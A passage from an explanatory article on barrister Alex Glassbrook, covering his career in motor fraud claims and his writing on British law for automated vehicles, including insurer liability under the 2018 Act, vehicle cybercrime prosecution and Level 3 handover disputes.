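# Alex Glassbrook, barrister and writer on the law of automated vehicles in Britain

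## Who is Alex Glassbrook, and how did a motor claims barrister come to specialise in driverless cars?

Alex Glassbrook is a barrister at Temple Garden Chambers in London who specialises in road transport law, especially the law of self-driving vehicles. For about twenty years he worked mostly on road traffic injury claims, insurance disputes, and compensation claims that insurers suspected were fraudulent. Then, in February 2017, he published *The Law of Driverless Cars: An Introduction*. Its publisher, Law Brief Publishing, described it in *Read a free chapter from the UK's first book* (2017) as the first book on how driverless cars would affect the law in Britain. He published two more books, in 2019 and 2024. Non-lawyers will probably come across his name in one of those books, in the consultations that preceded the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the framework for authorising and regulating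 such vehicles in Great Britain), or in press and radio coverage of driverless cars.

Most of the published information about Glassbrook's career comes from him, his chambers or his publishers, and even the legal directories print biographies that barristers and chambers supply. The dates and posts are consistent across the biographies, but the superlatives deserve more caution.

### Barristers, and the levels of driving automation

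A barrister is a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court and giving expert legal advice, usually on the instructions of a solicitor, who deals with the client from day to day. Most barristers in England and Wales are self-employed. They share premises, clerks and a name in groups called sets of chambers, but each runs a separate practice, so two members of one set can appear against each other in the same trial. To become a barrister, a student joins one of the four Inns of Court, the old professional societies in London, and after the exams the Inn "calls" the student to the bar. Lawyers measure seniority from the year of call. The new barrister then needs a pupillage, a period of training under experienced members of a set, and after that a tenancy, a permanent place in chambers.

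Driver assistance means features such as lane keeping that help a human driver, who remains responsible for the driving. An automated vehicle can drive itself, for at least part of a journey, without a person controlling or monitoring it. Book titles and news reports use "autonomous", "self-driving" and "driverless" to mean much the same thing. Engineers use a finer scale of automation, from 0 to 5, published by the Society of Automotive Engineers.

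| SAE level | What the vehicle does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or helps for a moment, at most | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout, as the driver |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the vehicle asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and copes if nobody takes over | Rides as a passenger while those conditions last |
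| 5 | Drives anywhere a human could | Rides as a passenger |

Lawyers care most about the step from Level 2 to Level 3, because at Level 3 a person may stop watching the road. The vehicle can still signal the person to resume driving, which is known as a transition demand, and much of the legal difficulty concerns the seconds after that signal.

The public, and sometimes the government, can be unclear about where driver assistance ends and self-driving begins. In April 2021 the British government announced that the first types of self-driving car could be on the roads that year. The University of Leeds' *Dr Basu co-authors article on automated lane-keeping systems and driver behaviour* reports that two Leeds academics, Subhajit Basu and Jo-Ann Pattinson, objected that the announcement was about cars with automated lane-keeping systems, and that similar technology was already in use. Glassbrook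 took up a related concern in May 2023, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Automated & Electric Vehicles*, in an interview with the website Cars of the Future. The interview was about the public's need for effective guidance on "hands free" driver assistance, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to keep watching the road.

### From English literature to motor claims

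Glassbrook wanted to be a barrister from childhood, after watching "Crown Court", a television series of fictional trials. He told the New Law Journal's *NLJ profile* (2020) that he had meant to take a law degree until a teacher pointed out that he could study something else first and convert to law afterwards. So he read English at Bristol University. In the vacations he visited a set of chambers, 12 KBW, to watch barristers at work. While still a student, he also worked as an outdoor clerk for a firm of solicitors, which took him into the Royal Courts of Justice.

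Legal 500's *Alexander Glassbrook*, a directory entry whose text Temple Garden Chambers supplied, gives the dates of his education and call to the bar. He finished his English degree in 1993 and the law conversion diploma at City University in 1994. In 1995 he passed the Bar Finals at the Inns of Court School of Law, and Middle Temple, which had given him scholarships, called him to the bar. He gained a postgraduate diploma in European Community law from King's College London in 2001.

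He did his pupillage at 1 Temple Gardens, now Temple Garden Chambers, won a tenancy there and has stayed. He told the *New Law Journal* that he was attracted by the amount of advocacy the set offered from the start. He also taught advocacy as a volunteer for the Inns of Court College of Advocacy, which trains barristers in courtroom skills. Much of that teaching was overseas, especially in Zimbabwe and Sierra Leone, alongside Desmond Browne QC, who headed the college's international committee for many years.

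Glassbrook (2017) described his practice before he changed direction in *Future Abuses of Driverless Technologies and Counter Measures*, a paper for a transport conference in Cologne in July 2017. His 21 years of cases involving motor vehicles had taken him into civil and criminal courts and into inquests, where a coroner establishes how somebody died. He had argued about who was to blame for a crash, how much compensation was due, what an insurance policy covered and whether training or equipment had been safe. In trials of suspected fraud he had appeared for both sides, but mostly for the insurer alleging it.

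Temple Garden Chambers' *Cases* lists *Alizada v Khan & Ageas Insurance Ltd*, reported in May 2015, in which Glassbrook acted for the insurer against a claim over a contrived road accident. A three-year investigation had found no direct connection between the claimant and fraudulent behaviour, but a great deal of circumstantial evidence. The court dismissed the claim and ordered the claimant to pay £50,000 in costs. In 2018 he represented an insurer that defeated a fraudulent claim for more than £80,000 in credit hire charges, the cost of renting a replacement car on credit while one's own is off the road. The list also includes several brain injury claims, and he acted for the defence in at least two of them.

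He has also represented injured people, including a cyclist in a marked cycle lane whose path a bus driver cut across while approaching a stop. The bus company settled on the basis that it was 99% liable. In another trial, he successfully defended a motorist who had taken emergency evasive action after someone else lost control on an icy road in the dark. Chambers choose which results to publicise, so these cases are a better guide to the kind of work he does than to how often he wins. Much of a motor claims barrister's work consists of reconstructing what one person saw and decided in a few seconds, and asking whether a reasonable driver would have done the same. When a car has no driver, it is no longer obvious whose conduct to judge.

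### The move into vehicle technology

Glassbrook has explained his interest in at least two interviews, with a different emphasis in each. In 2020 he told the *New Law Journal* about his interest in trial work. He had always enjoyed witnesses and advocacy, and the way the legal process deals with complicated motives, which he saw as common ground with studying literature. He said technology magnified those complications: "the relationship between human and automated decisions is fascinating in fact and law." If a Level 3 car issues a transition demand, the person in the driving seat is slow to respond, and the car hits something, a court has to work out what the software and the person each did in the same short interval, and how one affected the other.

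Glassbrook gives a fuller answer in Bloomsbury Professional's *Q & A with Alex Glassbrook*, which accompanies his 2024 textbook. Serious injury work was a large part of his practice, and he had met many people whose lives a road collision had changed: "I don't think you can see that without wanting to explore solutions." He argued that motor technology had both created risks and solved them, and that regulation had been a force for good when legislators did it well and in time, which they had not always managed. He put the search for something safer first among his motives, but also admitted to a long-standing enthusiasm for cars, bicycles and computers.

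Glassbrook gave both interviews after he had chosen to specialise, and the second helped to sell a book. The Cologne paper was written closer to the time of that choice, and its starting point is different from either interview's: staged accidents and what fraudsters might do with a driverless car. These explanations are compatible, since his practice included both injured clients and fraud trials.

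 None of the three names a particular case or client that set off the first book.

Fraud trials also gave Glassbrook a practical route into driverless cars, because they had required him to work with on-board cameras, phone data and telematics, the devices that record a vehicle's speed and movements. The publisher's biography for Glassbrook, Northey and Milligan's *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars* (2019) quotes the legal directories calling him "skilled in handling digital evidence and technology development issues".

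By then he was also advising people who build vehicles. The biography he supplied to the directory Chambers and Partners mentions contractual disputes and the testing of prototypes. The best-documented example is from May 2022, when Oxbotica, an Oxford company now called Oxa, ran a vehicle with nobody on board on a publicly accessible road. Glassbrook advised on the applicable law throughout the development of the test, working with the company's engineers and in-house lawyers, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Alex Glassbrook advises Oxbotica (now Oxa) on first UK test* (2022). This differed from claims work, in which a barrister normally becomes involved after something has gone wrong. The trade magazine Highways reported that Oxbotica had followed the government's 2019 code of practice for trials, which requires a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, to be ready and able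 to resume control.

### The e-scooter claim

Glassbrook returned to court work in a more recent case about a machine's alleged failure. Temple Garden Chambers' *Consumer Rights Act 2015 claim for injury caused by defective trial e-scooter* (2025) reports that Glassbrook, instructed by Jennifer Kelly of the solicitors Fieldfisher, acted for a man who had hired an e-scooter under an officially permitted trial. The client said the scooter suddenly malfunctioned while he was riding it. He fell and suffered multiple fractures.

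The legal basis was a contract. Part 1 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies where a trader agrees to supply goods, digital content or services to a consumer, and hiring out a scooter counts as supplying goods. The Act adds terms to such contracts whether or not the trader mentions them. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Antrobus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) lists the main ones: the goods must be of satisfactory quality, reasonably fit for their purpose, and as described. An injured rider who relies on these terms has to prove that the scooter fell short of the required standard and that this caused the fall. He does not have to prove, as he would in negligence, that the operator failed to take reasonable care, perhaps in inspecting or repairing the scooter.

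It helped that the scooter came from an official hire trial. The Law Society of Ireland's *London case could determine e-scooter rights* (2021), about a different rider's claim, explained that English law then allowed private e-scooters only on private land, which seemed to prevent anyone injured while riding one on a public road from claiming against a motorist. Scooters hired through official schemes were exempt from that restriction.

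Glassbrook's case settled before trial. It was due for a hearing to set a timetable and budgets and give directions on the disclosure of electronic documents when the operator accepted the claimant's Part 36 offer. This is a formal offer to settle that exposes a defendant to extra costs and interest if it refuses and does no better at trial. No judge decided whether the scooter was defective, although the chambers called it that in a headline, and the settlement binds only the parties.

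### Teaching, AEVlaw.com and professional standing

On 8 July 2021 Temple Garden Chambers launched AEVlaw.com, a blog on the law of automated and electric vehicles. Its announcement, *TG Chambers launches Automated and Electric Vehicle law blog, aevlaw.com* (2021), names Glassbrook and Emma Northey as editors. Northey, a barrister in the same chambers, had been a trading standards officer for 15 years, and LexisNexis' *Emma Northey* credits her with co-founding and designing the blog. In its first month the blog published a guest piece on reconstructing accidents involving these vehicles. Glassbrook has since written there about new legislation, e-scooters and other small electric vehicles.

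Soon afterwards, Imperial College London appointed him Honorary Senior Research Fellow in its Department of Civil and Environmental Engineering. His chambers announced the appointment on 14 December 2021 and said it recognised his work with the college on regulating automated vehicles. LexisNexis' *Alex Glassbrook* dates the appointment to January 2022 and gives the subject as road transport law. Glassbrook, who began with an English degree, teaches regulation there to transport specialists.

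Glassbrook's listings in the legal directories have changed with his work. In 2017 he wrote that he was among the barristers individually recommended for motor insurance fraud. In the 2026 edition of the Chambers and Partners guide to the UK bar, his only ranking is in Information Technology, at Band 3, which Temple Garden Chambers (2025) announced as a new entry in October 2025. The directory's editorial says he is particularly noted for expertise in autonomous vehicles. Imperial College London's *Mr Alexander Glassbrook* quotes Chambers and Partners calling him "the leading light in preparing the Bar for issues relating to driverless cars" in 2023, and Legal 500 placing him "at the cutting edge" of the field in 2024. Directories rely heavily on what clients and other lawyers tell them, so the rankings are evidence of his reputation among people who instruct barristers.

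He has also spoken about the subject to wider audiences, including on BBC Radio 4's "Law in Action" in June 2021. According to Temple Garden Chambers' page on him, he was due to speak on 23 March 2026 at a briefing on vehicle data for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. He was then due to discuss British and Japanese approaches to legislating for automated vehicles at a symposium in Tokyo and Kyoto on 3 and 4 April.

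## What did Glassbrook's early writing say about crime, data and the courts?

Glassbrook published *The Law of Driverless Cars: An Introduction* on 28 February 2017, when Britain had no statute on automated vehicles. The government had recently finished consulting on the subject and was due to announce the contents of a transport bill, so much of the book had to be about law that did not yet exist. According to Law Brief Publishing, the 156-page book covered accidents, insurance, data and privacy, roads, crime, employment and Brexit, and was for general readers as well as developers, lawyers, insurers and policymakers. It placed an "untidy transition" between present law and the law of a fully driverless future, and the publisher expected that transition soon. In a talk the next year, Glassbrook said that automated vehicles would share the roads "for a good while" with vehicles that people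 drive, which suggests one cause of the untidiness.

Parliament had passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 by the time of the 2019 edition, in which Glassbrook and colleagues gave crime and data a chapter each. He had already set out his argument about crime in July 2017, in the paper for the Cologne transport conference.

### Staged crashes

British motorists must insure against injuring other people, so someone hurt by a careless driver normally claims against that driver's insurer. Fraudsters abuse the system by staging a collision, inventing one, or pretending that a real one injured them. Glassbrook's Cologne paper cited a City of London Police page for an estimate that motor insurance fraud cost British insurers over £1 billion a year. Staged crashes accounted for only part of that total.

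Glassbrook expected driverless cars to attract the fraudsters who already staged collisions for compensation. Better sensors, speed limits and bodywork make a staged collision less dangerous for the person who stages it. The emerging view in 2017 was also that a manufacturer or insurer would pay whenever a fault in a driverless car injured someone, and Glassbrook thought this would make compensation look more certain to a fraudster. He accepted that the cars' own cameras and telematics would make such frauds easier to detect. But the risks of detection, prison and real injury had always existed, and had never deterred everybody. The weak point of his prediction is that he did not try to estimate whether the extra temptation would outweigh the greater risk of being caught, since an automated car records far more of a collision than most motorists could in 2017.

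Recent figures give the prediction little support so far. Insurers detected 51,700 motor frauds worth £576 million in 2024, according to the Association of British Insurers' *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion*. Hughes (2026) reported in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* that the value of detected fraud of all types rose 14% to £1.34 billion in 2025, while the number of fraudulent claims fell. These totals include only the fraud that insurers caught, so comparing them with the 2017 estimate would not show a trend.

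The type of fraud matters more here than the total. Aviva, one of the largest British insurers, detected 39% more motor fraud by value in 2025, but fraudsters were moving away from staged collisions and towards exaggerated claims for repairs, credit hire and injury, according to Insurance Times' *We work tirelessly to root out fraud and stop it*. These findings come from one insurer, and staging has not stopped. In June 2026 two men received prison sentences totalling more than nine years for a £275,500 fraud involving staged and fictitious claims, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Two men jailed for £275k motor claims fraud*. Nearly all of this fraud involved cars with human drivers, and there are still too few automated cars to tell whether they attract more staged collisions than ordinary ones.

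Glassbrook knew the methods well from his work for insurers, but a barrister doing that work mostly sees claims that somebody already suspects. He recalled that the courts took time to accept that motor fraud was more than "a suspicious corporate imagination" on the insurers' part.

### How the civil courts dealt with fraud

An insurer that suspects a staged crash often has only coincidences as evidence, such as the same postal address, mobile number or alias appearing in several claims. Glassbrook relied on *O'Brien v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, a 2005 House of Lords decision, to put such patterns before a judge. O'Brien was suing the police after the Court of Appeal quashed his murder conviction, and wanted to use evidence that the same officers had misbehaved in other cases. The Lords held that evidence of similar misconduct is admissible in a civil claim if it is relevant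 to the issues, with no stricter test. Under the same principle, an insurer can show a judge how the people and vehicles in one claim connect with those in others.

In *Fairclough Homes v Summers* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a judge may strike out a dishonest claim as an abuse of process, in exceptional cases even after a trial, if doing so is proportionate. The court declined to strike out the claim in that case.

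Other changes helped insurers. After *Francis v Wells* in 2007, an insurer that could not prove fraud could still argue that the claimant had failed to prove the claim. Costs rules introduced in 2013 removed a "fundamentally dishonest" claimant's protection against paying the other side's legal bill. A claimant who lied in a signed court document could go to prison for contempt of court. Glassbrook thought these tools worked, but all of them depend on the fraudster bringing a claim.

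### Crimes that would never reach a civil court

Glassbrook listed six foreseeable kinds of abuse. Two of them, faking an accident and covertly hacking a moving vehicle to cause one, would lead to a claim for compensation. The other four were holding one vehicle to ransom, threatening many vehicles at once, attacking a vehicle's controls out of malice, and stealing the data it holds. In those four cases an insurer would have no claim to defend, and only the police could bring the offender to court.

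Conventional cars were also at risk of being hacked. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reported taking remote control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes. The industry had since patched faults, and some companies were sharing security information. The government later issued guidance on vehicle cybersecurity, which *The Law and Autonomous Vehicles* (Channon, McCormick and Noussia, 2019) describes as non-statutory.

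Glassbrook thought section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 was suited to prosecuting a ransom attack on a moving car. Parliament had added the section in 2015 with attacks on critical national infrastructure in mind, and the legal academic Andrew Murray had written that prosecutors seemed unlikely to use it often, "if at all". A person commits the offence by knowingly doing something unauthorised to a computer that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, if they intend that damage or are reckless about it. Damage to human welfare includes death, injury and "disruption of facilities for transport". The maximum sentence is normally 14 years, but it rises to life where the act causes or risks serious harm through death or injury, or serious damage to national security.

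Prosecutors have since used section 3ZA against Owen Flowers and Thalha Jubair, who between 31 August and 3 September 2024 broke into the computer systems of Transport for London (TfL), which runs the capital's public transport. Both pleaded guilty in June 2026, and the following month a judge sentenced each of them to five and a half years. Flowers's sentence included ten months for attacks on American healthcare organisations. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) believes they are the first hackers successfully prosecuted under the section, according to its *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each*. The only earlier conviction, described in the CPS's *Former GCHQ intern jailed for taking top secret files home*, was of a student on a placement at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, who in 2022 copied secret files to his phone and took them home.

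The sentencing remarks in *R v Flowers and Jubair* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026) are directly relevant to Glassbrook's reading. The judge decided that the relevant harm was disruption of transport facilities and put the maximum sentence at 14 years, even though the attack had not stopped TfL running a safe and reliable network. Recklessness was enough for guilt. An attack on a moving car could endanger life, so its maximum could well be higher. There have been two prosecutions in eleven years, so Murray was wrong about "if at all", but that is not "often", and neither case was about a vehicle.

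### Who should investigate?

Glassbrook wanted the police to take the lead, but thought their existing policy worked against this. He quoted Derbyshire Police, whose inquiries into collisions without injury led to no further action in over 80% of cases. The force's policy was to resolve such reports at first contact where possible, without sending an officer, and in many cases to let insurers decide who was at fault. Its examples of collisions not worth prosecuting were low-speed bumps in car parks, while parking, and from behind. According to Glassbrook, fraudsters often used those situations and made the injury claim after the police had lost interest.

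He put this down mainly to police resources, but also to the insurers' own success. They had founded the Insurance Fraud Bureau to support police investigations, and had become so good at contesting fraud in the civil courts that the police could leave much of the work to them. But if someone had hacked a car to cause a crash, an insurer might look for the evidence too late. Glassbrook therefore wanted traffic officers trained to recognise and seize evidence of cybercrime at the scene, and suggested that this might mean attending every accident.

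Attending every accident would be very expensive, and Glassbrook said only that it would need investment, without estimating how much. His proposal would also move some of the cost of fighting fraud from insurers, his usual clients, to taxpayers. That is much easier to justify for an attack on a vehicle's controls, which endangers everyone nearby, than for a false whiplash claim.

The TfL investigation supports part of his argument. The National Crime Agency and City of London Police identified the two hackers, and the agency spent nearly two years on the case with police and prosecutors. But TfL knew it was under attack and reported it early, and the head of the agency's cyber crime unit said the convictions would probably have been impossible without that. When a car swerves for no obvious reason, the driver and the officer who attends may both be unaware that someone interfered with it.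 Glassbrook proposed roadside training for that situation, which the TfL case did not test.

Government policy on ordinary fraud has moved towards partnership rather than a handover to the police. Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* reports that the government published a Fraud Strategy for 2026 to 2029 in March 2026, with £250 million of investment, and that a new Online Crime Centre opened in April. The strategy expects insurers to share more intelligence with banks, police and regulators. Glassbrook also wanted co-operation, but he had suggested returning future transport crimes to the criminal process instead of leaving insurers to litigate them.

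### Why machines should not decide guilt

Some people in the fraud business hoped in 2017 that software would detect fraud. Glassbrook quoted the counter-fraud writer David Morrow, who had watched the program AlphaGo beat a leading human player at the board game Go and wanted an "AlphaFraud" to tackle suspicious claims. Glassbrook replied that detecting a fraud is different from proving it. A person accused of fraud is entitled to a fair hearing, so somebody must translate the software's reasoning into terms that people can "grasp, dissect and examine in the courtroom". Doing so might reveal gaps in the reasoning. He pointed to the safeguards that courts had developed for DNA evidence as a comparison, and warned that excitement about a new technology can lead people to overrate it.

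The distinction still matters. Aviva (2026) said its investment in data, analytics and specialist investigators was helping it detect more advanced fraud earlier, and it counted more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025. These claims are only suspected of being fraudulent, and a claimant who disputes the suspicion can require the insurer to justify it to a judge.

Glassbrook also held that deciding whether to punish someone should "always be a human rather than a mechanical process". He treated the alternative as plainly dystopian and gave little further argument. He concluded, slightly more cautiously, that interpreting evidence would have to remain mainly a human activity "at least until" people could completely explain both their own thinking and that of machines. This argument could therefore weaken if machines became easier to understand, but his objection to automated verdicts does not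 depend on how well anyone understands the software.

### Laws before harm

Glassbrook was also concerned about the pace of legislation. Temple Garden Chambers' *Streets Ahead* (2017) summarises his November 2017 article for the magazine *PI Focus*, in which he saw American and European Union lawmakers moving faster than Britain's. He returned to the subject on 18 April 2018 in a talk to the Rotary club in Harpenden, his home town. The text of the talk is in Temple Garden Chambers' *Robots on Wheels* (2018).

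Railways, factories and motor cars had all led to safety legislation, but Glassbrook told the audience that the law should not be left to catch up by itself again, because laws that arrive after the event come "at the cost of much suffering beforehand". He cited official figures showing that 1,792 people were killed and 24,101 seriously injured on Britain's roads in 2016, among 181,384 casualties in all. He thought automated vehicles could probably reduce that toll very greatly, so he wanted the law to be ready for the technology and did not want to hold the technology back.

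He also said people underestimated how close full automation was, citing the facts that BMW had announced a new campus for autonomous driving and Stanford was teaching students to build autonomous robots. This showed serious investment, but not that a car could cope with an ordinary British road. By his own account, mass-produced cars had reached only Level 2, where the driver still has to watch the road.

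No technology is perfectly safe, so Glassbrook did not expect the law to demand perfection. He saw some force in requiring an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a human driver, and preferably safer, but added that how to prove it was "another question entirely". He considered both the demand for perfect safety and the trolley problem too absolute to help much in setting a standard. The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle will hit, so it assumes that injury is unavoidable.

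Glassbrook also made some practical remarks about road design. He cycled to work across London, partly on a lane separated from motor traffic by a high kerb, and over a bridge with barriers installed after the 2017 terrorist attacks. He suggested that automated systems would probably find divided roads easier to navigate, so separating road users for other reasons might also prepare the roads for driverless cars. But he noted that many streets in old towns are too narrow even for two-way traffic, which limits how widely this could be done.

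### Data and monopoly

Glassbrook said that connected cars would gather, exchange and store information worth a lot of money, and predicted that data security and privacy might become "the new battlegrounds of risk". He was speaking a week after Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered questions in the US Senate about the company's use of personal data. A new Data Protection Bill was about to become law, but Glassbrook also pointed to the Human Rights Act 1998, which brought the European Convention on Human Rights, including its right to privacy, into British law.

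The Act is a less complete answer than the talk may have suggested. It binds public authorities, such as a police force that wants a car's location records, but affects private companies only indirectly, through how courts interpret and develop other law. A passenger worried about what a manufacturer does with journey data would usually look first to data protection law.

His views on fraud and privacy are also in tension. Cameras, telematics and location records had helped him expose false claims, but the same records show where innocent people go. In Cologne he had called protecting travellers' privacy as great a challenge as traffic cybercrime, but he did not say there or in Harpenden who should be able to see a car's data or how long anyone should keep it.

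He ended the Harpenden talk by asking who owned the technology. Street mapping, the robots of the American company Boston Dynamics and the AlphaGo program had all belonged to Google at some point, though a footnote said Google had reportedly sold Boston Dynamics the year before. He compared this with the American railways of the early twentieth century, when President Theodore Roosevelt won a Supreme Court case to stop a monopoly from forming. Glassbrook thought that preserving competition in transport held lessons for driverless cars, but he did not propose a particular rule.

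## Who pays when a partly automated car crashes, according to Glassbrook's books?

Who pays depends mainly on whether the person in the driving seat still had to watch the road. If so, that person is the driver, and anybody hurt in the crash brings an ordinary negligence claim. If the car was driving itself, and the government had listed it as able to do so safely, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the car's insurer pay even if nobody was careless. Glassbrook covered both kinds of claim in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Driverless Cars*, his 2019 book with Emma Northey and Scarlett Milligan, and again in a much longer textbook in 2024.

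### An ordinary negligence claim

A claimant has to prove that the driver owed them a duty of care, that the driver breached it, that the breach caused the accident, and that the claimant suffered injury or other loss as a result. Glassbrook and colleagues note that the duty is rarely disputed, because the courts have long accepted that drivers owe one to other road users. A driver breaches it by falling below the standard of a reasonable driver. The standard is the same for inexperienced drivers. In *Nettleship v Weston* in 1971, the Court of Appeal applied it to a learner on her third lesson. Most claims therefore depend on facts, such as who moved into whose lane.

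When a careless driver causes a crash, the driver's compulsory insurance pays the victim, but the driver cannot use it to claim for their own injuries. If a car was driving itself, there may be no careless driver to sue. The victim might have to prove that the manufacturer sold a defective product, which is usually slower and more expensive. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the purpose of British law on compulsory motor insurance had historically been to compensate victims quickly and fairly. Parliament wanted that to continue when cars drove themselves.

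### How the 2018 Act works

The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* applies only to vehicles on a list kept by the Secretary of State for Transport. A vehicle qualifies if the minister considers it designed or adapted to be able to drive itself safely in at least some circumstances, and if it may lawfully do so on British roads. It counts as "driving itself" only in a mode in which no one is controlling it or needs to monitor it.

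If a listed and insured vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the resulting death, injury or property damage. The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. Insured people can claim too, so someone injured in the driving seat can recover from the car's own insurer. The insurer is not liable for damage to the car itself, goods it was carrying for payment, or property in the insured person's custody.

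An injured person's own carelessness, known as contributory negligence, reduces the payment. The Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault, so that a judge can weigh it against the claimant's carelessness. A person in charge of the car cannot claim at all if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting it begin driving itself when that was inappropriate. Somebody who switched on a motorway system in a busy town centre might therefore get nothing, but a pedestrian hit by the car could still claim.

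An insurer may also refuse or limit payment to an insured person if the accident resulted directly from software changes that the policy prohibited and that the person made or knew about. The same applies if the person failed to install a software update that they knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but may then recover the money from the insured person at fault, as far as the policy allows.

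Finally, the insurer can claim against anyone else who was liable to the victim, including a manufacturer or another driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listed car driving itself hits a pedestrian who has stepped into the road without looking. The pedestrian's injuries would justify £100,000 in compensation, but a judge finds the pedestrian 25% to blame, so the insurer pays £75,000. The insurer believes that a faulty sensor delayed the braking, and seeks the £75,000 from the manufacturer. It must prove what the pedestrian would have had to prove against the manufacturer, such as a defect that caused the injury. If it fails, it bears the cost itself, and the pedestrian does not have to wait for the outcome.

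The difficult argument about fault therefore still happens, but between two companies. Glassbrook and colleagues made this point in 2019, and added that some claims would fall outside the Act and that victims could still sue in negligence if they preferred.

### A scheme waiting for cars

The insurer's liability under Part 1 of the Act, *Automated vehicles*, took effect on 21 April 2021. The legal scholar James Goudkamp called the Act by far the most significant legal development to date in the United Kingdom on civil liability for damage caused by automated vehicles. In May 2021, on the programme "Law Talks with Toks", Glassbrook discussed how a claim might work, according to Temple Garden Chambers (2021). The following week Joshua Rozenberg interviewed him on BBC Radio 4's "Law in Action" about claims under the Act and about proposed changes to the Highway Code.

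But the government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* still showed no vehicles in May 2026, and no crash could lead to a claim under the scheme while the list was empty. This may soon change, because companies must get their vehicles listed to join the government's driverless pilot, as Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) explains. Still, progress has been gradual. In *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, Popa (2026) reported in September that London's first robotaxi service, run by Uber with cars from the British company Wayve, used human drivers. The cars had private hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

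Parliament has also amended the scheme, but the changes were not yet in force on 11 June 2026. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will abolish the list and apply the insurer's liability to vehicles that the minister has authorised. A vehicle will count as driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised feature switched on, so a court will no longer have to ask whether anybody needed to monitor it. Insurers will still be directly liable to victims, as HCR Law's *Introduction of driverless vehicles* (2026) notes.

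Whichever version applies, much depends on whether the system was on at the moment of impact. *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a government call for evidence from December 2025, sets out the consequences. If the system was on and the car caused the crash, an injured person in the driving seat can claim compensation. If it was off and that person caused the crash, a conventional policy pays nothing for their injuries unless they bought extra cover. Insurers rely heavily on what drivers tell them, but a person in a self-driving car may not have been watching the road. The government was therefore exploring ways to give insurers the car's records, and weighing this against privacy and manufacturers' commercial secrets.

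### The lane-change example

The free first chapter of the 2019 book is mostly about cars that the three authors thought the 2018 Act would not cover. They ask the reader to imagine sitting in a new Level 3 car on a dual carriageway, doing 50 miles per hour in the middle lane. It is about to move left for the next exit, and a small red car is slightly ahead in the left-hand lane.

The car indicates and begins to drift across. The person in the driving seat feels this is too early and would have left more space. But the car has cameras, lasers and satellite positioning, and may even be communicating with the red car, so the person trusts it. The car fails to slow down. The person reaches for the override too late, and the collision leaves the passengers with minor injuries.

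In the authors' second version, the person overrides the car as soon as it begins to drift, cancels the indicator and returns to the middle lane. A blue car behind has already accelerated into the space that seemed to be opening, and hits the back of the person's car. The person has the same doubt at the same moment in both versions, and crashes both times. The authors warn that a judge could too easily blame either decision with hindsight.

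They list what a court would weigh:

- whether the car gave a warning or asked the person to take over, and how much notice it gave
- how quickly people react, and how easy the override was to use
- how well the person was concentrating, and when they first noticed the risk
- any reason to leave the car alone, such as dense fog in which its sensors might see better than a human

On the first version, these factors conflict. The car made no request, which helps the person in the driving seat, but that person had noticed the danger and hesitated, which an opposing barrister would certainly emphasise. Somebody who had been daydreaming would not have to explain a hesitation, but the authors doubted that courts would forgive a loss of focus either.

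Even if the person should have intervened, the claimant must show that intervening would have made a difference. A car at 50 miles per hour covers about 22 metres every second, so the result could depend on how long the person needed to react and how long the car needed to hand over control. The authors expected such cases to need evidence about reaction times, the model's controls and the data the car had recorded. They also expected these cases to become significantly more technical and expensive. If an employee was supervising the vehicle remotely, a court might also have to consider connection delays.

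Dividing the blame could be even harder. In another of their examples, a Level 3 car is overtaking a cyclist on a country lane when the cyclist veers out. The person in the driving seat grabs the wheel and steers away, but a speeding car comes round the bend and hits them. That person, the cyclist, the manufacturer, the oncoming driver and the garage that maintained the software might all be partly responsible.

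### Should people have to intervene?

The authors then asked whether the law should expect people to override a car on their own initiative, or even allow it. They thought that manufacturers were unlikely to make an override physically impossible, but that the law could treat an unauthorised one as negligent.

They saw a good case for letting the car drive without human intervention. If the main benefit of automation is to remove human error, it makes little sense for a human to second-guess the machine, usually with less information than it has. People who rarely drive will also lose their skills, or never properly acquire them, yet have to use them in emergencies. They cited evidence given to a House of Lords committee that human error contributed to 90–95% of road accidents. That figure shows the room for improvement, but not how many of those accidents an automated car would avoid or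 what new ones it would cause.

The case for intervening was that early systems would make mistakes, because programmers cannot anticipate every combination of traffic, weather and road. Many people would also find it unpalatable to have to sit still while a car steered them into danger. The authors did not choose between the two positions, but suggested that imperfect software and poor human intervention together might justify banning Level 3 cars. They also doubted that Parliament could solve the problem with detailed rules, which would date quickly and could not cover every situation.

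The Law Commissions, the public bodies that recommend law reform, had provisionally proposed a simpler rule, under which a "user-in-charge" (a person able to take the controls) would not be responsible for how the car drove while an automated system was properly engaged. Glassbrook and colleagues found this attractive for Levels 4 and 5 but inappropriate for Level 3. They argued that if somebody has to monitor a car at all times, the law should be able to examine how well that person did so.

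### The problem with Level 3

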